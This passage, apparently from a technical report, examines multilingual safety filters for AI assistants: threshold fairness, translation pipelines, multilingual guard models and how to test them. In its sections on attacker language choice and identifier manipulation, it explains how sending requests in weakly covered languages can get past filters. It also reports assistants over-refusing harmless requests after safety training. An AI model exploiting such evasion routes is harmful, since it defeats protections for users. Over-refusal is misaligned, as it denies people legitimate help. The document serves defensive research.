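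Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in this, because an operator that suffers from poor accuracy in one group has a reason to collect better data for that group. That argument is more persuasive for a lender that loses money on bad decisions than for a safety filter, where missed messages would also harm other people. They also define a weaker condition, "equal opportunity", which equalises only one of the two rates and doesn't require random decisions.

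Good calibration doesn't remove the conflict. Let x be the average score of harmless messages, y the average score of harmful ones and μ the share of messages that are harmful. If the scores are calibrated, the average score over all messages must equal μ:

(1 − μ)x + μy = μ

Suppose two languages have the same x and y but different values of μ. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, a perfect filter. This is the core of the proof in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). So if harmful messages are more common in one language than in another, an imperfect filter that is calibrated in both can't also give the two languages the same average score for harmless messages and the same average score for harmful ones. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a way around part of this: keep the scores calibrated and equalise the error rates only in the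 decisions based on them. An operator can do that with separate thresholds, but in a case like D it would still have to make the filter worse for the better-served languages.

Some philosophers doubt that equal error rates are the right aim. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure. Language D illustrates why they may not be sufficient. At a threshold of 2.5, the filter blocks harmless messages from Language D speakers exactly as often as from English speakers, but it protects Language D speakers from far fewer harmful ones.

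### The attacker's choice of language

Someone who wants to get a harmful request past the filter can write it in another language, because translation tools are free and good. The filter's protection against such a sender therefore depends on its highest miss rate in any language, not its average across languages.

| Rule | English | B | C | D | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold everywhere | 16% | 7% | 31% | 50% | 50% |
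| Same false positive rate | 16% | 16% | 16% | 69% | 69% |
| Lowest expected cost | 16% | 16% | 16% | 60% | 60% |
| Same miss rate | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Equalising false positive rates halves the miss rate in C, but for an attacker who can use D, it raises the miss rate from 50% to 69%.

The size of the language also matters, because a higher threshold in a small language prevents fewer wrongful blocks in total but creates the same security risk. If D makes up 1% of a million messages, lowering its false positive rate from 6.7% to 2.3% spares about 440 harmless messages, but every attacker on the service can use the extra opening, however few people speak D. Speakers of D could fairly reply that the total is irrelevant to them, since each of them is three times as likely as an English speaker to have a harmless message blocked, because of what other people might do in their language.

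This argument assumes that the attacker knows which language is weakest. Results for assistants suggest this isn't obvious in advance, because the weakest language differs from model to model. An attacker could try several languages, but repeated attempts help even in one language. If each attempt had an independent 16% chance of passing, four attempts would succeed about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a service can notice an account whose messages it keeps blocking. Still, if a test counts a request as successful when any of several versions gets through, the result partly reflects the number of tries, as Neuwinger and colleagues note in their own work.

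An attacker also needs the assistant to understand the request and give a useful answer, so a weak filter helps little in a language the assistant handles badly. With a miss rate of 69% in D and 16% in English, D is the better choice for an attacker unless the assistant is less than 23% as useful in D as in English (16 divided by 69). At the shared threshold, where the miss rate in D is 50%, the figure is 32%.

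Few current assistants are likely to be that bad in a language with even a small written tradition. Even in Yoruba, the weakest of the African languages in the tests described earlier, older assistants left only 38% of harmless prompts unaddressed. The 25 models that Du and colleagues tested answered 98.8% of reading questions correctly in English, 95.0% in Swahili and 83.5% in Tamil, using human translations. Choosing the right answer about a passage is easier than writing detailed instructions, so these figures probably overstate how useful the models would be to an attacker. But the protection that poor comprehension provides shrinks with each generation of assistants, and it disappears fastest when an operator upgrades the assistant but keeps the old filter.

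The weight of this argument depends on who sends the harmful messages. Many people who send threats or abuse write in their target's language, so the miss rate in that language is the relevant measure of protection. For these messages, an operator that equalises false positives improves protection in C and weakens it in D. For requests where a single success could do great damage, such as help with a biological weapon, determined attackers matter most, and the highest miss rate in any language is a better measure of the risk.

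### When the system gets the language wrong

Separate thresholds depend on a language identifier, a program that guesses which language a text is in. Many identifiers represent each word and its fragments as lists of numbers, average these lists over the text, and use the result to calculate a probability for each language they cover. A text of only a few words may provide very little evidence for this calculation, especially if several languages share those words.

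In *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026) tested GlotLID, an open identifier that recognises more than 2,000 languages. It gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 on whole sentences and 0.31 on single words. It labelled the English fragment "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. When the researchers trained a similar identifier on single words as well as sentences, the average rose to 0.50 for single words and was 0.96 for sentences.

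Informal and mixed text cause further errors. In *DIVERS-Bench*, a test of eight language identifiers (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025), GlotLID's F1 score fell from 93 on professionally translated sentences to 72 on tweets. On code-mixed text, the identifiers rarely named both languages. The best result was 16%, for Basque mixed with Spanish, and none reached 1% for Hindi mixed with English. They often named only one of the two, favouring dominant languages such as English. A filter could therefore apply its English threshold to a Hinglish message whose harmful part is in Hindi.

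Published accuracy figures for language identifiers are often too optimistic, according to *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026). The study had native speakers label web text in 109 languages and found that no existing identifier did well on every type of text. Sometimes there isn't one correct label. People disagreed on 3.2% of the lines that several of them had labelled, and more than half of those disagreements were between two kinds of Arabic, such as Standard and Egyptian. An operator that sets a threshold for "Arabic" has to decide whether the dialects need their own thresholds, and an identifier may not be able to tell the dialects apart.

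If the system mislabels a message's language, the filter can be more likely to misjudge the message than it would be with one shared threshold. In the invented example, harmless messages in B that the system mistakes for C get a threshold of 1.5, and the filter blocks 16% of them, compared with 2.3% when they are labeled correctly and 6.7% at the shared threshold. Harmful messages in C that the system mistakes for B get a threshold of 2.5, and half of them pass, compared with 16% when they are labeled correctly and 31% at the shared threshold. The shared threshold would do better only if the system accidentally mistook more than about a third of harmless B messages for C, or more than 44% of harmful C messages for B.

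Wrong labels also affect the data an operator uses to choose the thresholds. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, proved that the adjustment for equalised odds still reduces unfairness between two groups when some group labels in the fitting data are wrong, on two conditions. The labelling error rates of the two groups must not add up to more than 100%, and the labelling errors must be unrelated to the classifier's own errors. If either condition fails, the adjustment can increase unfairness. The second condition is doubtful for languages, because short, romanised and mixed messages are hard for both the language identifier and the filter. The proof also assumes that the true group is available when the system is in use, but it isn't available to a filter running on live messages.

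A sender can also cause identification errors deliberately, because the language identifier reads text that the sender wrote and so gives them some influence over which threshold applies. Misleading the identifier helps only when thresholds differ between languages, and the most a sender can gain is the difference between the strictest and the most lenient threshold. The further apart the thresholds are, the more the system's security depends on the identifier, which nobody designed to withstand manipulation.

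An operator can limit the damage by choosing carefully which threshold to apply when the language identifier is unsure. Applying the lowest threshold among the likely languages removes the incentive to confuse the identifier, but it treats everyone who writes short or mixed-language messages more strictly. Falling back on the shared threshold is fairer to them and leaves a smaller opening than the most lenient threshold would. Relying on the account's language setting doesn't solve the problem, because the user can change it.

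### Compromises

No threshold makes the filter work in D as it does in English, but an operator can set different rules for different kinds of harm. For the gravest harms, it can cap the miss rate in all languages and accept the resulting false positives. For milder harms, it can set equal false positive rates across languages. In D, capping the miss rate at 30% would need a threshold of 1.48 and would block 16.5% of harmless messages, which is far too many for a general filter. A filter that covers only a narrow subject may separate harmful from harmless text better, since most everyday messages have nothing to do with that subject. Proving that the cap holds is difficult because it takes labelled examples of the gravest harms in languages where few examples of any harm exist.

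Sending uncertain cases to a second model helps more, at least in theory. Suppose the filter in D uses a threshold of 1 and passes the messages that reach it to a larger model instead of blocking them. If the larger model correctly judges 90% of both harmful and harmless messages, the final false positive rate would be 3.1% and the miss rate 24%, compared with 6.7% and 50% at the shared threshold. The larger model would have to read about 31% of messages in D, but if D is 1% of traffic, that is only 0.3% of all messages. Anthropic's two-stage filter, described earlier, saves money in the same way. Alanova and colleagues recommend a second check for their own filter because similarity alone catches little on varied prompts.

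The calculation assumes that the second model makes different mistakes from the first. If both were trained mainly on English data, they may misclassify the same messages, and the second will fail to correct many of the first one's errors. The first model must also identify which cases are uncertain, and the Tamil results suggest that confidence predicts errors less well in the languages where help is most needed.

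Instead of blocking a message, the operator can hold it for human review, ask the user to clarify or limit what the assistant may do next. These milder responses make a false positive less harmful, so the operator can set a lower threshold. In D, if a review burdens a harmless sender a quarter as much as a block, the threshold that minimizes the total harm from errors falls from 2.25 to 1.33. The system would then review 75% of harmful messages and 20% of harmless ones, whereas blocking at the old threshold stopped only 40% of the harmful ones.

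Human review works for a suspicious payment or a post that can wait an hour, but it does little good after the assistant has sent dangerous instructions. It also requires reviewers who read the language well. Meta's experience with Palestinian Arabic, described earlier, suggests that such reviewers may be hardest to find where the filter is weakest.

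## Translating first or training on more languages

Changing the threshold helps little when the scores of harmless and harmful messages overlap, as they do for language D in the invented example. To reduce the overlap, the operator can translate every message into English, where the filter works best, or retrain the filter on examples in more languages.

### One message by way of English

Suppose a message arrives in language D. A language identifier detects the language, a translation model turns the message into English, and an English filter scores the translation. If the score is below the threshold, the system sends the original message to the assistant. The assistant's reply goes through the same steps before the user sees it.

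With perfect translation, D would have the English error rates, 2.3% false positives and 15.9% misses, instead of 6.7% and 50%. In practice, some harmful messages will look harmless after translation, and some harmless ones will look harmful. If q is the first share and r the second,

miss rate = (1 − q) × 15.9% + q × 97.7%

false positive rate = (1 − r) × 2.3% + r × 84.1%

because the filter passes 97.7% of English text that looks harmless and blocks 84.1% of text that looks harmful. If q is 20% and r is 3%, the miss rate is 32% and the false positive rate 4.7%, so D is still better off on both. Translation would keep reducing misses until it spoiled 42% of harmful messages. It would stop reducing false positives once it spoiled just 5.4% of harmless ones.

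Translating idioms and slang can cause both false positives and missed detections. A common endearment in Levantine Arabic literally means "may you bury me", which an English filter could score as a threat. A slur with no English equivalent may be translated as the neutral name of a group, which the filter then passes.

Translation also adds a delay, because the filter can't start until the translator has finished. If the operator sets a time limit, a system that passes messages that exceed it will miss some harmful ones, and a system that blocks them will block some harmless ones. Translating the assistant's replies is harder still, because users expect to see them as they are written and a translator often needs the whole sentence.

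Many translators are language models trained to refuse harmful requests, and some refuse to translate harmful text. The English filter then receives the refusal instead of a translation, classifies it as harmless, and the system passes the original message. The operator could block every message the translator refuses, but then any refusal of a harmless message becomes a false positive.

### Seventeen languages with and without translation

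*Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) compared translation with direct classification on human-written, human-labelled comments, both toxic and harmless, in 17 languages. For each language, the researchers took the best AUC from combining five translation systems with English classifiers, and compared it with that of the best off-the-shelf classifier that handles the language directly. An off-the-shelf classifier is one trained on a different kind of data from the test. In seven languages, they could also test a purpose-trained classifier, which is trained on data from the same source as the test. The table orders the languages by the amount of text in a large web collection.

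| Language | Web documents (millions) | Direct, off-the-shelf | Direct, purpose-trained | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 605 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| German | 428 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 406 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| French | 333 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Italian | 219 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Portuguese | 190 | 0.69 | – | 0.79 |
| Turkish | 89 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
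| Arabic (Levantine) | 58 | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Ukrainian | 48 | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| Thai | 36 | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 21 | 0.46 | – | 0.44 |
| Hebrew | 14 | 0.44 | – | 0.44 |
| Tamil | 5.5 | 0.42 | – | 0.44 |
| Malayalam | 3.4 | 0.38 | – | 0.45 |
| Telugu | 2.8 | 0.43 | – | 0.49 |
| Kannada | 2.3 | 0.42 | – | 0.45 |
| Amharic | 0.3 | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Translation beat the off-the-shelf classifiers in 13 of 16 languages and the purpose-trained ones in three of seven (Amharic, German and Turkish). If scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the invented example, and the operator allows 5% false positives, translation would cut the miss rate from 76% to 20% for Turkish but raise it from 37% to 46% for Levantine Arabic.

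Four of translation's 13 wins are doubtful. They come from the six languages, Hindi to Kannada in the table, where the AUC was below 0.5 with or without translation, meaning the systems ranked harmless comments above toxic ones more often than not. Five of the six datasets come from one collection of comments in Indian languages, and someone may have read its labels the wrong way round. If so, the four wins would become losses. In the other ten languages with an off-the-shelf classifier, translation won nine times.

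Translation also had more chances to score well, because the researchers picked its best result from as many as 20 combinations of translator and classifier, while several languages had only one off-the-shelf classifier. When they used the same classifier with and without translation, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages, though they again chose the best translator for each language.

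Bell and colleagues found that translation helped more in languages with more web text and better translations. NLLB, a dedicated translation model, was more sensitive to both than the general language models were. The link with translation quality makes sense, because a bad translation loses the harmful meaning. The evidence for the link with web text is weaker, because six of the 12 languages in that comparison are the six with an AUC below 0.5. In the table, the largest gains over off-the-shelf classifiers are in Turkish and Ukrainian, which have far less text than Russian or German. Amharic has the least text and the highest AUC, from translations by a small Llama model. The datasets also differ in where the comments came from and how they defined toxicity, so the researchers advise against relying on the result for any single language.

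They also tried replacing the classifier with a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to label each comment as toxic or not. The model did better after translation in six of the seven languages with the least text, and a small English classifier did better still. But those seven languages are Amharic and the six with doubtful results.

All the classifiers were small models trained to detect toxic comments. A current multilingual filter would probably do better in a comparison with translating first. Requests for dangerous help may also lose less meaning in translation than insults do, because such requests depend less on slang.

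### Translators that refuse

When Bell and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the translator, it refused to translate some comments. Refusals were most common in Thai and well below 1% in eight other languages. The researchers then trained the model on ordinary translation examples, which reduced refusals in every language. Annotators checked a sample of comments that the original model had apparently refused, and the retrained model had translated all of them.

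The retrained translator raised the AUC in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly ones with plenty of text, but lowered it in some low-resource languages. Fixing refusals this way can therefore widen the gap between languages.

Blocking text that the translator refuses to translate requires recognising the refusal, which is also harder in some languages. In small samples checked by annotators, all the apparent refusals in Thai and German were real, compared with only 40% of those in Levantine Arabic.

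### X-Guard

*X-Guard* (2025) describes a system of this kind for 132 languages. The system identifies the language of a message, translates the message into English and passes the translation to an English filter. The developers trained the translator on harmful text so that it would translate such text instead of refusing or garbling it.

The system's accuracy was 97.2% in English and 70.4% across the 132 languages. Since the same English filter makes the final decision, most of the drop probably comes from translation. Accuracy combines false positives and missed harmful text, so it doesn't show how common each error was. On a test where half the text was harmful, 70.4% could mean that both error rates were about 30%, or that the filter blocked nothing harmless and missed 59% of harmful text.

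Llama Guard 3 8B did better than X-Guard without translation in French, Spanish and Italian, three of the eight languages that Llama Guard 3 officially supports. This fits the comparison of toxicity classifiers, where translation usually beat a classifier trained on other data but only sometimes beat one trained for the task. Translation is most useful in languages that have a good translator but no well-trained filter, and there are fewer such languages than the figure of 132 suggests.

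### Three filters trained on more languages

A filter trained on more languages doesn't need a translator when it runs, but developers still rely on translation to make its training data. PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard and IndicGuard are mainly existing language models retrained on such data.

| | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard | IndicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages claimed | 17 | 119 | 11 |
| Training examples | 1.91 million | 1.19 million | about 25,000 per language |
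| Source of text outside English | 77% of all examples are translations, the rest real conversations | Translation into 15 additional languages, plus other collected and generated text | Google Translate |
| Source of labels | Several language models and an existing English dataset | Votes among Qwen models, checked against human labels | Existing dataset labelled by people and language models |

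For *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) translated an English collection of harmful and harmless prompts and replies, then added 430,000 examples from real conversations with chatbots. They gave each translation the label of its English original. To check this, they had three people judge each of 50 examples per language. Agreement between the labels for the originals and the translations was 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but agreement between individual judges was only 0.46. Translation had preserved the harm in most cases, and the main uncertainty was over what counts as harmful.

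Mixing in the real conversations made PolyGuard more reliable across different kinds of test, but it still worked unevenly across languages. On MultiJail, the set of harmful prompts described earlier, its F1 score was 94 in English and 86 in the other languages. On XSafety, it was 72 in English and 35 in the other languages. The other filters tested also lost accuracy on XSafety outside English, so the test's labels may explain some of the drop. *PL-Guard* (2025), which presents a safety test for Polish, names PolyGuard's dependence on machine translation as a limitation and finds that large gaps remain for languages such as Polish.

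The 119 languages claimed for Qwen3Guard are those covered by the Qwen3 models it is built on. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) by Alibaba's Qwen team, 13 languages make up about 95% of the safety training data, and Chinese and English make up nearly half. For roughly 100 of the 119 languages, the filter therefore has to rely on safety training in a few major languages and on Qwen3's existing ability in the others.

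The Qwen team paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar structure, such as requests to make a weapon and to make a cake, so that the filter wouldn't treat the shared words as a sign of harm. The team also found that doubling the share of harmless examples made the filter pass more borderline text. The mix of labels thus works like a threshold, and if it differs between languages, the filter will be stricter in some than in others even when the operator sets one threshold for all.

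IndicGuard covers English and ten major South Asian languages. Its developers took most of their material from English, but the examples about caste, religion and local politics were in Hindi, and they translated those into the other nine languages. *IndicGuard* reports an average F1 score of 0.88 for prompts in the developers' own tests, with English only about 0.01 above the other languages. The score for culturally specific prompts was slightly lower, at 0.85. The test prompts came from the same translated dataset as the training prompts, so the filter would probably score lower on messages that people write.

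### How the three filters do in other researchers' tests

On the hate speech sentences described earlier, PolyGuard and the larger Qwen3Guard separated hateful from harmless text about equally well on average. PolyGuard missed fewer hateful sentences only because it flagged more of both the hateful and the harmless sentences. The simple prompts in *BabelSafe* showed the same trade-off between misses and false positives.

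The Bangla test compares PolyGuard, which had no Bangla safety data in its training, with IndicGuard, which had about 25,000 Bangla examples. In Bangla script, the two missed similar shares of unsafe prompts, and PolyGuard blocked fewer harmless ones. PolyGuard is nearly twice the size and had much more safety data in other languages, which may have made up for the lack of Bangla data. Whether a filter was trained on a language is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work better in that language than another filter.

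Two papers on competing systems list F1 scores for Qwen3Guard by language. In *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which may repeat the Qwen team's own figures, the 4-billion-parameter version scored about 92 on toxic prompts in English and 84 across the languages not listed separately. WildGuard, a filter trained on English data, fell from 94 to 38. So multilingual training or a stronger multilingual base model helps, but it doesn't close the gap. Indonesian had the fourth-largest share of Qwen3Guard's training data but the lowest score of any named language, 75. That may be due to the test, since Qwen3Guard scored about 88 on Indonesian in a different comparison, reported in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026).

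Qwen3Guard also has a label for "controversial" text, which an operator can treat as harmful (strict mode) or harmless (loose mode). In the tests listed in *YuFeng-XGuard*, loose mode helped some languages more than others, raising the largest version's F1 score by 4 points in Korean, 8 in English and 12 in Russian.

If IndicGuard's developers tested it on the standard version of XSTest, its false positive rate was at least 25%, not the zero they claim. XSTest is a set of English prompts that includes safe ones with alarming words. The standard version has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, and the filter flagged 263, so at least 63 of the flagged prompts would have been safe. The developers' percentages fit a test of 450 prompts in which they counted 449 as unsafe and one as safe.

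### Checking translated training data

Bad translations in the training data can train a filter to misclassify prompts. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much removing them helps. Their filter, MLJailDe, detects prompts written to get around an assistant's safeguards. They translated 270 harmful and 270 harmless English prompts into ten languages, including Bengali, Burmese and Swahili.

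For each prompt and language, a model produced three translations and then translated each one back into English. Another model scored how closely each back-translation matched the original, from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped any translation that scored below 4. They then tested the remaining translations on an assistant. A harmless prompt had to draw a similar answer, and a harmful one still had to draw a harmful answer. The researchers kept the best translation that passed, if any did.

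The checks kept about 73% of the possible harmless translations but only 36% of the harmful ones. The table gives approximate error rates for three versions of the filter, calculated from the published precision and recall on 330 harmful and 330 harmless test prompts.

| Training data | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.3% | 89.4% |
| All translations | 5.2% | 1.5% |
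| Checked translations | 0.3% | 2.7% |

Adding the translations, even unchecked, removed nearly all the misses but introduced some false positives. Checking the translations removed most of those false positives but let a few more harmful prompts through. These extra misses may come from an uneven mix of training prompts. Half the English prompts were harmful, compared with only about a third in the other languages, so the filter could learn to treat those languages as a weak sign that a prompt is harmless. The researchers gave harmful examples extra weight overall, but didn't adjust the weight for each language. HaloGuard's developers tried to avoid this problem by translating both harmful and harmless prompts into every language.

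The last row also shows the best of five runs. Averaged over all five, the false positive rate was about 2% and the miss rate 3.4%. By those averages, checking the data mostly reduced one type of error while increasing the other. Jiang and colleagues got a larger improvement by replacing the underlying model with a multilingual version of it, after which the filter blocked about three harmless prompts and missed no harmful ones.

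They also trained versions of the filter that each left out one language. The filter still did well in nine of the ten omitted languages, but in Burmese it missed five of 30 harmful prompts and blocked two of 30 harmless ones. With so few prompts, each error changes the rate by more than three percentage points. The tests also used translations of the same 60 prompts in every language, so the good results are weak evidence of how the filter would handle other topics.

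### Training the assistant with templates

In October 2026 Neuwinger and colleagues reported a way to make multilingual training data without the translator refusing. The data is for training the assistant itself, not a separate filter. A language model replaces the words that make a request harmful with labelled gaps. The remaining template is harmless, so the translator will accept it. The model then fills the gaps with harmful terms to make requests the assistant should refuse, and with harmless terms to make similar requests it should answer.

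The researchers expanded English requests into 44 languages and used them to train several small open assistants. Each assistant was first fine-tuned on examples of good refusals and good answers. It then went through preference training, where it learned from pairs of replies to the same request, one marked as better. The table shows results on HarmBench requests in up to 60 languages. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, and all figures are percentages.

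| Assistant | Attack success, before | After fine-tuning | After both stages | Over-refusal, before | After fine-tuning | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 23.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |

After training, the two Apertus models answered fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. Llama answered far fewer harmful requests but refused slightly more harmless ones, and on the study's other test set it improved on both measures. Olmo also answered fewer harmful requests, but it went from answering almost every harmless request to refusing about one in five.

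Fine-tuning alone raised over-refusal in three of the four assistants, and preference training brought it down again. For Apertus, 91% of the preference pairs concerned harmless requests, which probably explains the drop. Almost all the short requests in the researchers' safety data were paired with refusals, so they added short harmless requests with answers. Otherwise the assistants could have learned to refuse requests for being short, much as HaloGuard's early version learned to block Chinese.

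Some of the over-refusal may be reasonable. Safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, and most of the additional refusals after fine-tuning were partial or hedged answers. The loss of general ability was clearer, with Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems falling from 84.0 to 68.5.

The training left out 16 of the test languages, including Basque, Hausa, Nepali and Welsh. The over-refusal columns below are plain averages of the published rates for those 16 languages.

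| Assistant | Attack success, 43 trained languages | Attack success, 16 held-out languages | Over-refusal, 16 held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 | 6.9 → 5.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 | 2.3 → 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 | 4.0 → 6.8 |

The protection carried over almost fully to languages the assistants hadn't trained on, and so did Olmo's extra refusals. Some languages were exceptions to these averages. In Zulu, which was held out, Apertus's attack success rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%. In Amharic, which was in the training data, Olmo's rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. One possible reason is that Olmo had seemed safe in Amharic because it could barely answer, and training improved its Amharic as well as its refusals. Apertus's over-refusal in Yoruba rose from zero to 27.3%. Some of the figures for single languages are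 based on few replies.

The same templates could supply matched harmful and harmless examples for training a filter, but Neuwinger and colleagues didn't train one. An assistant that refuses in a new language also uses its general ability in that language, and a small filter may have less of that ability.

### The languages that remain

Both approaches depend on machine translation, so they tend to leave out speakers of the same languages. The NLLB translation model covers about 200 languages and X-Guard covers 132, while Joshi and colleagues classify more than 2,000 languages as having almost no data. For most of these, an operator has neither a translation model nor training examples.

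Training data often omits even languages that have translators. PolyGuard, like its benchmark, covers no African language and only one each from South and Southeast Asia. Some filters do well in languages they were not trained on, but most of the evidence comes from languages related to the trained ones. *IndicGuard* reports F1 scores from 0.75 (Konkani) to 0.84 (Nepali) for prompts in six languages that its developers left out of training, all related to Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, which they included.

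Translated training data also contains little dialect, romanised text or code-mixed text, because translators usually write the standard language in its own script. Training the filter on every written form, as BanglaShield's developers did, is an easy remedy once a language has any labelled data.

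## How to test a filter in each language

After changing a threshold, adding a translator or retraining a filter, an operator needs to know whether speakers of each language are better off. The operator can run harmless and harmful messages in each language through the filter at one threshold, then count the harmless messages it flags and the harmful ones it misses. The comparison is reliable only if the messages are equally hard in every language and there are enough of them to tell a real difference from chance.

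A test can attribute a difference in error rates to language only if the content is the same in every language, which usually means translating one set of messages. Estimating the error rates that users face requires messages that native speakers wrote, with their own slang, spelling and subjects, and these won't match from one language to the next. An operator can run a separate test with each kind of message.

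The harmless messages should also resemble the harmful ones. The test protocol in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* pairs each harmful message with a harmless one that shares as many of its words as possible. It also calls for some harmful messages without alarming words, so that a filter can't pass by recognising vocabulary. The test needs a separate group of everyday harmless messages too, because only they would reveal a fault like HaloGuard's.

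Filters also change their verdicts after trivial edits. LinguaGuardBench measured this with a whitespace edit and several English rewordings, and any test of translated messages can include the same controls.

### Who translated the test

The translator can change the result as much as the language does. Du and colleagues found that their 25 decision models lost accuracy at English thresholds. They also gave those models the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a language model's translation. The questions came from two benchmarks: Belebele, which tests reading comprehension, and XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

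| Benchmark and language | English | Human translation | Language model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belebele, average of 13 languages** | 98.8 | 94.1 | 97.7 |
| Tamil | 98.8 | 83.5 | 92.6 |
| Hindi | 98.8 | 90.2 | 97.6 |
| German | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| **XNLI, average of 10 languages** | 91.2 | 81.2 | 87.1 |
| Vietnamese | 91.2 | 76.8 | 86.2 |
| Swahili | 91.2 | 80.0 | 84.4 |

The models scored higher on the language model's translation in all 23 pairs of benchmark and language, though only 12 of the differences were individually large enough to rule out chance. The average gap from English shrank from 4.7 points to 1.1 on Belebele and from 10 points to 4.1 on XNLI. Du and colleagues suggest that a language model's translation stays close to the English original, which makes it easier for other models to follow than text written or translated by a person. A test built from such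 translations would therefore understate the gap that users experience.

Neither benchmark concerns safety, and one language model made all the translations. Human translations aren't a perfect reference either, because a translator's mistake can make a question unanswerable and exaggerate the gap.

The same study's safety results fit the pattern, but they are weaker evidence because each language had only one kind of translation. On PolyGuardPrompts, the models lost less than 2 points in Swahili, normally one of their worst languages, and at least 4.4 in German and French. The researchers' language model translated the Swahili prompts, while the German and French ones came from the benchmark's own, older machine translation. The bias may therefore be specific to recent language models rather than to machine translation in general.

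Overall accuracy on safety tasks fell by 15 points in Swahili and 5 in Tamil, but this may not mean the models work better in Tamil, because people translated the Swahili toxicity items and a language model translated the Tamil ones. The models were also right on only about 57% of the English toxicity items, so doubtful labels may account for part of the drop in Swahili.

Good human-written text is expensive. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reports that translators for one 28-language benchmark earned between $19 and $54 an hour. A cheaper method is to have people correct a model's output. Combining machine translation with rewriting by a model and human correction cut the error rate of the Bengali translations in another benchmark, LinguaSafe, from 71% to 12%.

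Text by native speakers can also be unrepresentative. AraSafe collected 12,000 prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt. Testing only on formal writing can miss problems. Assistants that seemed safe on formal Indonesian prompts gave unsafe answers much more often when the prompts were in colloquial Indonesian or Javanese.

### How many messages a test needs

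Suppose a filter blocks none of 300 harmless messages in Swahili. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no blocks is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

So the test is consistent with a false positive rate of about 1%. A stricter convention, which allows 2.5% instead of 5%, gives 1.2%. In the earlier example of a million messages, a filter with a 1% rate would wrongly block 9,900 of the 990,000 harmless ones.

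If a filter makes no errors in n messages, the upper limit on its error rate is roughly 3/n. An operator therefore needs about 3,000 harmless messages with no blocks to show that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%. Ordinary traffic in a widely used language can supply that many, if someone checks that the messages are harmless.

Harmful messages are harder to find, and a small sample gives an imprecise miss rate. If a filter misses 10 of 50 harmful messages, its measured miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 33%. Comparing languages takes even more data. A test needs about 2,300 harmless messages in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a false positive rate of 1% in English and 2% in another language. Matched messages can reduce that number if the same ones tend to cause errors in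 both languages.

These calculations assume that each message is independent evidence, but messages built from the same template are not independent. In the eleven-language test of hate speech, each language had about 140 hateful sentences built from only about 20 templates. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* calculates that this made the differences expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as they would have been with independent sentences. By that measure, the 140 sentences provided as much evidence as roughly 50 independent ones.

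### Why the worst language looks worse than it is

Many reports compare the best-served language with the worst-served one. In a small test this difference is too large on average, because it picks out the luckiest and unluckiest results. If every language has the same error rate p and n test messages, the expected difference is about

d × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where d grows with the number of languages and is 3.08 for ten. With an error rate of 10% and 100 messages per language, the square root is 3 percentage points, so ten equally served languages would show a difference of about 9 points between best and worst. The study's simulations give the same answer. The table shows the expected difference, in points, when the true error rate is 10% in every language.

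| Languages compared | 100 messages each | 400 messages each | 800 messages each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The bootstrap, a common way to estimate a margin of error, fails for the difference between the highest and lowest rates. It redraws the test messages at random many times and recalculates the difference each time. Because this difference can't be negative, the bootstrap's interval never included zero in the simulations where the true difference was zero. When the true difference was 10 points, the 95% interval contained that value only 64% to 76% of the time.

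A permutation test works better. The tester shuffles the filter's results among the languages, keeping the number of messages in each language fixed, and recalculates the gap between the best and worst languages. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the gap would be if language had no effect. If the messages come from templates, the tester keeps the results from each template together when shuffling. The next table shows the results for four of the five systems in the hate speech test, in percentage points.

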